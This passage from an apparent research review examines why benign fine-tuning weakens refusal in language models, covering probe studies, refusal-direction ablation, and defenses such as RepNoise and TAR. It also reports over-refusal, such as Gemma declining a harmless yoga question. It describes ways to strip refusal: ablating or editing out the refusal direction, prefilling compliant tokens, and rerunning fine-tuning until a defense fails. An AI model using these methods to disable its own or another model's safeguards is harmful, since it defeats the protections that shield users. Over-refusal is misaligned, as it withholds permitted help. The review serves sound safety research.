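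They also examined the model's internal states just before it wrote the first word of a reply. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's state after one layer with the state from the original model. Making this swap after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. The reverse swap made the original model prefer compliance.

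The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because after the final layer the software only rescales the state and converts it into word scores. Replacing that state replaces almost everything that determines the first word, wherever in the model the damage began. The smaller effects of swaps at earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that the fine-tuned model's later layers can turn an originally safe state into compliance. But each swap changed the state at only one position in the text, and the later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's states at every other position.

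### Restoring refusal

Guo and colleagues found that refusal was easy to restore. In a model trained on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered harmful compliance without further training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000.

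They take this as evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harmful requests intact. The opening-phrase test cannot show that learned refusals survived, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in a pretrained model that had never had safety training. Retraining with 10 examples is stronger evidence, because Bianchi and colleagues needed at least 100 to begin reducing harmfulness in pretrained models, although their training settings were different. Probes, which test internal states directly, also suggest that much of the information survives.

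Developers should still be cautious about this repair because Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Zbib and colleagues found that models trained only on refusals began refusing most harmless prompts within 10 to 30 steps.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used curvature itself to design a repair. Their aim was to make harmful answers less likely while changing task performance as little as possible. The weight change is

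$$\Delta = H_{\text{keep}}^{-1}\, g_{\text{harm}}$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $H_{\text{keep}}$ is the curvature of the loss on data where the model should stay the same. Suppose two directions are equally good at making harmful answers less likely, but the task curvature is 100 in one and 0.01 in the other. The update then moves 10,000 times as far in the flatter direction. Calculating the full curvature matrix would be impractical, so the method approximates it and changes only the LoRA weights.

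Bach and colleagues trained three models on Dolly and tested them on 382 AdvBench requests. A lower task loss means better performance on Dolly.

| Model | Harmful compliance before training | After LoRA | After repair | Task loss after LoRA | Task loss after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

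The repair removed most of the damage with a small loss in task performance. It also raised Qwen's VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1. However, when the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply, Llama-3.1 gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.4% after fine-tuning, and 63.0% after the repair. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, retraining the model on a few refusals. The benefit of using curvature is therefore uncertain.

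Bach and colleagues argue that the repair is possible because fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss on harmful answers. Across six models, the losses on individual harmful answers before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.995. But a correlation does not change if every loss falls by the same amount, so it could stay near 1 while all the harmful answers became more likely. Their comparison of curvature patterns, which found a difference of only 1.46%, is also unaffected by a uniform rise or fall in curvature, so it does not contradict the 11.2-fold rise that Guo and colleagues measured.

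### Where the explanations conflict

Springer and colleagues assume high curvature in the aligned model, while Guo and colleagues found that refusal training lowered their estimate of the curvature about a hundredfold. According to the quadratic formula, a drop that large should make the damage from a given weight change a hundred times smaller. But the model trained on about 10,000 extra refusals still reached 59.6% harmful compliance, compared with 75.4% without them. Either the estimate doesn't reflect the true curvature well, or the weights moved too far for the formula to apply.

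The example with two openings shows how the formula can fail. When a model refuses with probability 0.999, the true curvature is very low because small changes in the scores barely affect that probability. If fine-tuning then shifts the scores until both openings are equally likely, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.02, but the actual value is 0.69. A model can therefore be very flat at its starting point and still have an edge that fine-tuning can reach. This would reconcile the flattening with the safety basin, but it also means curvature at the start is a poor measure of how much training a model can withstand. None of these papers tests this reconciliation.

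The theory of Springer and colleagues treats training as continuous in time, so the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product. Halving the rate and doubling the steps should leave both the path and the damage unchanged. Experiments have often found lower rates safer, but they generally did not add steps to compensate. Under the theory they were shorter runs, so their results are consistent with it. A decisive experiment would lower the rate and increase the number of steps in proportion.

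The warm-up result from Qi and colleagues is the closest to that test, and it counts against the theory. In the theory's terms, their warm-up shortened the SAMSum run by less than 1%, which would lower the fourth-power bound by only about 3%, yet it prevented most of the damage. The size of the earliest steps seems to have an effect that a theory of infinitely small steps leaves out.

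## What the model still represents after refusal weakens

Models that refuse less after benign fine-tuning can still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The largest study of this question examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. A simple classifier could still use the models' internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This does not show that the models use the distinction, and researchers disagree about how models represent refusal.

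Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training, but they did not test this. A model that complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning may no longer separate them from harmless ones, or it may still separate them but not act on the difference. Harmful compliance rates rise in both cases, so they cannot show which one has occurred. The repair depends on which it is, because a model that still separates the requests only has to learn to act on the difference, not learn the difference again.

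### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is the model's internal state at that point. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these states that controls refusal. For every layer and for several tokens at the end of the prompt, they calculated the difference $r$ between a model's average states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each difference is a direction, and they kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal and changed little else.

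To remove the direction from a state $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction at every layer and token greatly reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

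The same removal can also be made permanent by editing the weights, without training. But its success depended on the model and the system prompt. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. The Llama result suggests that refusal does not always depend on this one direction.

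The direction is also hard to interpret, because an aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones. It could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. Chat software puts each request into a template, which usually adds a few tokens after the request to mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers compared the model's states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. The model has read the whole request by both points.

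The most informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the request's last token, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the chat template's last token. Models also refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were left out.

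The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the states at the request's last token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to distinguish them. They followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

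A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mainly to produce words that models use when refusing. This weakens the refusal half of the test, because if the direction itself makes "No" more likely, the answer could stay the same even if the model's assessment of the request had changed. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence because the answer did change.

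Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal harmfulness signal. However, they used openly harmful training data and did not test benign fine-tuning.

### A test on 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on harmless data in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight aligned models with LoRA on five data sets, using three seeds each, producing 120 fine-tuned versions. They made another 18 by updating all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the data sets. Every run took 200 steps and used 1,600 examples.

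For each aligned model, the researchers fitted probes to its states on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, with a separate probe for each layer and token position. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions' states on 288 new requests of each kind. This tests whether the fine-tuned models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same way, whereas refitting the probes would show only that the information was still there in some form.

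Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. The next table covers LoRA training of the seven models that are not mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Training data | Versions with weakened refusal | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
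| Dolly | 18 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median rise of 15 points |
| GSM8K | 3 of 21 | Small, except rises of 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | Small |

Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more, with final rates of 41% to 84%. In the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three instruction data sets weakened refusal in all nine runs, but the rates reached only 11% to 22%.

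The seed could affect which group a version fell into. In the LoRA runs, seeds typically differed by 5 points, but Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. Full fine-tuning of Llama on Dolly varied even more, from 53.5% to 84.4%.

### What changed just before the answer

Cao and colleagues measured how well a probe separated the two kinds of request with

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}}$$

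They divided each fine-tuned model's value by the value for its aligned model, so 1 means no change. They also reported AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

At the request's last token, fine-tuning had almost no effect on the separation between harmful and harmless requests. It stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size in all 138 versions, and AUROC was at least 0.9987. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, but the probe still distinguished them from harmless ones as well as it had before fine-tuning.

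Where refusal had weakened, a typical state at this token moved by about half the distance between the aligned model's average states for harmful and harmless requests. But harmful and harmless requests remained just as far apart along the direction that the probe measures.

At the template's last token, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size where refusal had weakened and 87% where it had held. The table gives the ranges for LoRA training, with 15 versions of each model.

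| Model | Versions with weakened refusal | Separation left where refusal weakened | Separation left where refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Ministral-8B | 9 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
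| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9 | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |

Within each model, every version with weakened refusal had less separation left than every version that kept its refusals. Some of the margins were tiny, and the rule has exceptions if the line between the two groups is drawn at 5 or 15 points instead of 10. Across all 138 versions, without dividing them into groups, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87.

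The separation shrank because harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. Where refusal had weakened, the probe at this token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when it used the aligned model's threshold. But it still ranked the two kinds of request well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would have separated most of them.

The drift also differed between requests to the same model. Cao and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After Llama was trained on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria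 fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its standard refusal. Scores measured at the request's last token rose slightly for all three requests.

### Checks on the result

The model computes the first word of its answer at the template's last token. Since fine-tuning trains the model to begin its answers differently, many kinds of information might become harder to read there. To check this, Cao and colleagues fitted a control probe to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its class, a property unrelated to harm.

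| Probe and position | Separation left where refusal weakened | Separation left where refusal held |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Length, request's last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harmfulness, template's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Length, template's last token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Information about length also became harder to read at the template's last token, so part of the change there is unrelated to safety. But scores on the harmfulness probe differed much more between versions that kept their refusals and versions that did not. In all eight models, every weakened version scored lower on this probe than every other version. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

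Where refusal had weakened, fitting a new harmfulness probe to each fine-tuned model raised the remaining separation at the template's last token from 0.38 with the frozen probe to 0.67. Fine-tuning had therefore rearranged some of the information that the frozen probe no longer detected, but the new probes did not recover the rest.

The nearly perfect scores at the request's last token come partly from the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could use differences in style. Pairing requests with the same number of words did not change the result, but on requests from other collections, the probes were weaker even in the aligned models. On those requests, the separation in versions with weakened refusal fell to a median of 0.84 of its original size at the request's last token, and to 0.46 at the template's last token. The distinction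 therefore still survives better at the request's last token, but fine-tuning leaves it fully intact only for requests like those used to fit the probes.

This also limits the probe's value as a safety monitor. Even on the aligned models, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from the new collections. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Cao and colleagues say that a monitor calibrated on the aligned model keeps working after benign fine-tuning, but a developer would need to recalibrate either probe on more varied requests before relying on it.

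### What the probes cannot show

A probe can show that a model's states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a model's states differed between three forms of prompt as early as the first layer, but did not predict refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 until layer 31. The early differences therefore cannot explain refusal by themselves.

Cao and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes can detect harmfulness even in models that have had no safety training. A probe that still works after fine-tuning may therefore be detecting something the model learned in pretraining, so its success does not show that the effects of safety training have survived.

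The change at the template's last token is closely tied to refusal, but it may not cause refusal to weaken. A model about to begin a helpful answer must be in a different state from one about to apologize, so the probe may partly be measuring the coming refusal. The change was already visible by the middle of the network in five of the eight models. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing is compatible with the change helping to weaken refusal, but a state that only reflects the coming response could also move a long way before the model's most likely first word changes.

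The study did not settle the question for models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it almost stopped reasoning after training on the instruction data, so they could not fairly compare its answers before and after. The probes gave a similar pattern, with no loss at the request's last token and some loss at the template's last token.

### Do text models lose both?

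In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used harmless spoken questions to fine-tune three models that accept speech. In the worst case, compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. They conclude that these audio models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it, whereas fine-tuning a text model overwrites both abilities.

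The researchers who claim that text models lose the ability to detect harmful requests after fine-tuning did not measure that loss. They cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues and work by He and colleagues. Both sets of experiments showed that refusal weakens, but neither tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The results from 138 text models are direct evidence against the claim.

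The evidence that audio models keep detecting harm is also indirect. The part of each model that converts sound into internal features stayed frozen during training, so its output could not change. The language model that processes those features did change, and Roh and colleagues tracked only the refusal direction there. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average strength of that direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to about 8. This shows that the refusal signal weakened, but not whether the language model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

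Better evidence that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests comes from adding a system prompt that told them to refuse such requests. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 0% in Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. To follow this instruction selectively, the models should have needed to recognize which requests were harmful. However, these results cover only harmful requests, so the prompt may also have made the models refuse harmless ones.

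### One direction, several, or no separate subspace

Removing one direction can stop a model from refusing even if other directions also affect refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to find directions that stop refusal when removed, cause it when added, and have little effect on harmless answers.

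They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, except the one where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. All the models had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

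Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they removed the others, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together stopped refusal more effectively than removing the usual single direction.

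This is good evidence that refusal has several parts, though they may be less distinct than they appear, because the search used the same target answers for every direction, and the researchers had produced those answers by manipulating the usual refusal direction. They also did not test how fine-tuning changes the cones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons or because a request was unclear. But adding any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. According to the paper, this is because all refusals share a core set of internal features, while other features affect the style of particular kinds of refusal.

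Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety occupies a separate part of the model. Some defenses assume that safety training changes the weights within a particular subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations. If so, a developer could filter harmful changes out of a later update. The researchers tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

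Researchers trained aligned models on math data mixed with 20% harmful data, then filtered the resulting update using the main directions of the original alignment update. For Qwen2.5-7B, the unfiltered update raised math accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. One filtered version lowered the harmfulness score to 1.56 but lost most of the math gain, with accuracy at 75%. A filter of the same size built from random directions gave the same accuracy and a lower harmfulness score, 1.40. The alignment directions were therefore no better than random ones at separating harmful changes from useful ones.

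Ponkshe and colleagues also examined internal states and found that harmful and harmless prompts use overlapping subspaces. This does not refute the probe study, because two sets of states can share a subspace and still be linearly separable, although Ponkshe and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that they are not. Suppose every harmful request gives a state near +1 on one axis and every harmless request gives a state near −1 on the same axis. Both sets occupy the same one-dimensional subspace, yet the sign separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured states at the last token of the model's answer, whereas Cao and colleagues measured them before the answer began. The overlap results are still a serious problem for filters on weight updates.

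### What each view predicts about repair

| View | Repair that should work | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has lost the distinction | Retraining on a wide range of harmful and harmless requests | Probes still found the distinction in all 138 versions |
| The model keeps the distinction but refuses less | A few refusals or a clear instruction | Guo and colleagues restored refusal with a few safety examples, and a system prompt worked in audio models |
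| Refusal depends on one direction | Preserving or restoring that direction | After replay, the direction was a poor guide to how safe a model was |
| Refusal depends on several directions | Restoring several of them and checking each | No direct test after benign fine-tuning |
| Safety has no separate subspace in the weights | Changing the data or the loss, because filtering the update also removes useful learning | Filtering cost Qwen2.5-7B most of its gain in math |

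Some of these views could be true together. A model could keep the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, turn it into refusal through several directions, and store all of this in weights it also uses for other tasks. The recovery of refusals from a few examples fits that combination, but supports it only modestly without a measure of over-refusal.

*HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in a model's representations. Its training method links them, in both the prompt and the model's answer, so that a strong harmfulness signal should also produce a strong refusal signal. The paper reports better safety without a loss of general ability, but the method mainly targets jailbreaks rather than damage from fine-tuning.

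Nobody has yet shown that the harmfulness signal Cao and colleagues found at the request's last token can restore refusal in a fine-tuned model. Researchers could test this by strengthening the refusal signal at the template's last token only when the probe at the request's last token gives a high score. If the model then complied with fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, the harmfulness signal would be useful for repair, even if the fine-tuned model had stopped using it.

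## How the original safety training affects later fragility

The same later training can weaken refusal much more in one model than in another, partly because the models were made safe in different ways. Using more safety data, or including safety text near the end of pretraining, can reduce this weakening. Some researchers have designed safety training specifically to survive later changes, but independent testers have been able to remove most of the claimed protection. The evidence comes mainly from open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and many of the tests used openly harmful training data.

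### Similarity between safety data and later data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning would overwrite refusals more easily when its data resembled the original safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They trained each one on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful requests with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

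To test this, they compared a model's internal states on each safety example with its states on the data for a later task. They then trained versions of the model for safety on only the most similar, the least similar or random examples, and fine-tuned each version on the task. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests. For the most and least similar examples, the starting rates are averages over versions built for four tasks.

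| Safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The least similar examples protected better than the most similar ones in all eight comparisons on these two harmless tasks, across both model sizes, by about 6 points on average. But in three of the eight, random examples did worse than the most similar ones, which the hypothesis does not predict. The largest gap, 10.3 points, came from Llama-2-13B after SAMSum, where the versions with less similar data had also started about 6 points lower on average.

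The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the model trained on the 1,000 safety examples most similar to that dataset gave harmful answers about as often as the model with no safety training. Using all the safety data nearly halved that rate, though the model still lost many of its refusals.

A developer releasing a general chat model cannot know what other people will train it on. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service could keep several models trained on different safety data and choose the one whose data least resembles the customer's. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data, known as replay, may be simpler. For the model trained on the 5,000 most similar safety examples, making safety examples 3% of the SAMSum data lowered the final rate from 39.0% to 4.3%. Using less similar safety data in the original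 training lowered it by only 3.3 points.

### Safety text at the end of pretraining

*Similar Models Learn Differently* tested whether an even earlier stage, the training before SFT, also matters. The researchers started with a copy of OLMo-2-1B trained on 49 billion tokens and made six versions, each trained on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text: web text filtered in one of two ways, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of norms and values, or safety text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft answers with critiques. All six versions then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on general preferences.

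After SFT, the versions scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then weakened refusal in all of them, but by different amounts. The table compares results for the main web-text version and the safety-text version, averaged over three seeds.

| Test requests | Refusal lost after web text | Refusal lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
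| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

A developer who tested the two models after SFT would have had no reason to expect this difference. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a low rate of harmful compliance before fine-tuning was weak evidence that a model would keep refusing harmful requests afterward.

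The safety text protected refusals better when it came last. When the researchers trained two versions on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points if the safety text came second and 35.9 points if it came first. This protection is unlikely to come from imitating refusal phrases, because the text about norms and values contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection.

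The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 points in the safety-text version. Since both had learned the task equally well, the smaller drop was not due to the safety-text version learning less.

However, the safety-text version also refused more harmless requests, and a harmfulness classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two versions' answers. The safety text seems to have preserved a broad tendency to refuse but had much less effect on how much harmful content the model produced.

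The effect also shrank in models with more pretraining. On the full test sets, the advantage of safety text was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The safety text was always 500 million tokens long, so its share of the training data fell as pretraining grew. Matching the original share of about 1% after 4 trillion tokens would take roughly 40 billion tokens of safety text, and the study did not test whether that would restore the protection.

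### Model size and safety method

Larger models have not kept their refusals better than smaller ones under the same training. In the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, Llama-2-13B with all the safety data gave 53.3% harmful answers after fine-tuning on SAMSum, compared with 29.7% for the 7B model. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data, harmfulness scores out of 1 were 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 for its 8B version. The score also rewards specific and convincing answers, so the larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better.

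The same problem affects comparisons between pretrained models and their chat versions. After training on harmful data, the chat versions of Qwen3 generally scored lower than the pretrained versions, but the chat versions of Llama 3 scored higher. The Llama chat models refused about as often as the pretrained ones and wrote better answers when they complied, so their higher scores do not show that safety training made their refusals more fragile.

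A method that protects against jailbreaks may not protect against fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) compared ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version trained by representation rerouting, which changes the model's internal states on harmful requests to block jailbreaks. Averaged across five kinds of fine-tuning designed to remove refusals, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of HarmBench jailbreak prompts and the rerouted model with 84.8%.

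### Safety training that anticipates later changes

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's internal states on its original safety examples. Their method trains the model to keep giving safe answers despite such shifts:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{safety}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a shift added to the model's internal states, and $\rho$ limits its size. At each step, the software estimates which shift would raise the safety loss most, then updates the weights with that shift in place. This takes two passes through the model and doubles training time. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) applies the shift to only some layers to save memory.

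Vaccine's benefit was modest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify movie reviews, using data that was 10% harmful examples. After this fine-tuning, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, and the model trained with Vaccine did so 48.2% of the time. With clean data, the rates were 48.6% and 42.4%. But the Vaccine model's rate was already 43.8% before any fine-tuning, so, as in the Lisa experiment, the clean data did no measurable damage.

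Another method, Booster, simulates a change to the weights instead of the internal states. In effect, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \delta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, $g$ is its gradient and $\delta$ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would teach the model, so lowering it should make harmful training less effective. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Booster with Vaccine. The combination produced less harmful content, while Booster alone preserved more refusals. They tested only ten prompts with one run per setting, however, so chance could explain the difference.

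*Representation Noising* (2024) presents RepNoise, which tries to remove the information that harmful training would build on. RepNoise's loss has three parts, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, another preserves its abilities on harmless tasks, and the third pushes its internal states on harmful text toward random noise. If those states no longer carry useful information, an attacker should have to teach the model much more from scratch.

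Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, simulates a longer attack. The software repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that future copies should end up safer:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

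The first term measures safety after the simulated attack, and the second preserves the model's other abilities. TAR takes the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it directly to the original, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the copy would take a lot of computation.

The choice of safety loss also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss very large for the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertain predictions, and for refusal they used the DPO loss.

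TAR helped refusal only a little. After the five kinds of fine-tuning, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of HarmBench jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its conversation score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, was 6.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. TAR did more to suppress dangerous knowledge. Across up to 26 attacks, accuracy on questions related to hazardous biology averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

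### Changes in the tests that undid the protection

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had released and found that ordinary changes to the test could make the protection disappear. They tested RepNoise on harmful requests but TAR only on dangerous knowledge, so the TAR results do not directly show what would happen to the refusals of a model trained with TAR.

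| Change | Effect on RepNoise | Effect on TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the data, with five seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | In all three setups tested, at least one run recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Using a standard training program | Protection failed more consistently | Attacks became more reliable |
| Changing the learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Protection failed consistently |
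| Using LoRA | Not reported | Protection largely failed, as TAR's developers had also found |
| Adding the usual chat format to test questions | Not reported | An earlier version's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Training only on harmless data | Harmful answers largely returned | Dangerous knowledge largely returned |

The original code for the RepNoise defense did not shuffle the fine-tuning data, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeating the test always gave the same result. That result fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found with shuffling, but it did not show how often the defense failed. An attacker could run the training several times and keep the most harmful model.

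The last row is the most relevant to accidental damage. RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, though He and colleagues had selected these examples because they weaken refusal. If the defense had removed the model's ability to give harmful answers, harmless data should not have restored it. Both defenses seem to have hidden information without removing it.

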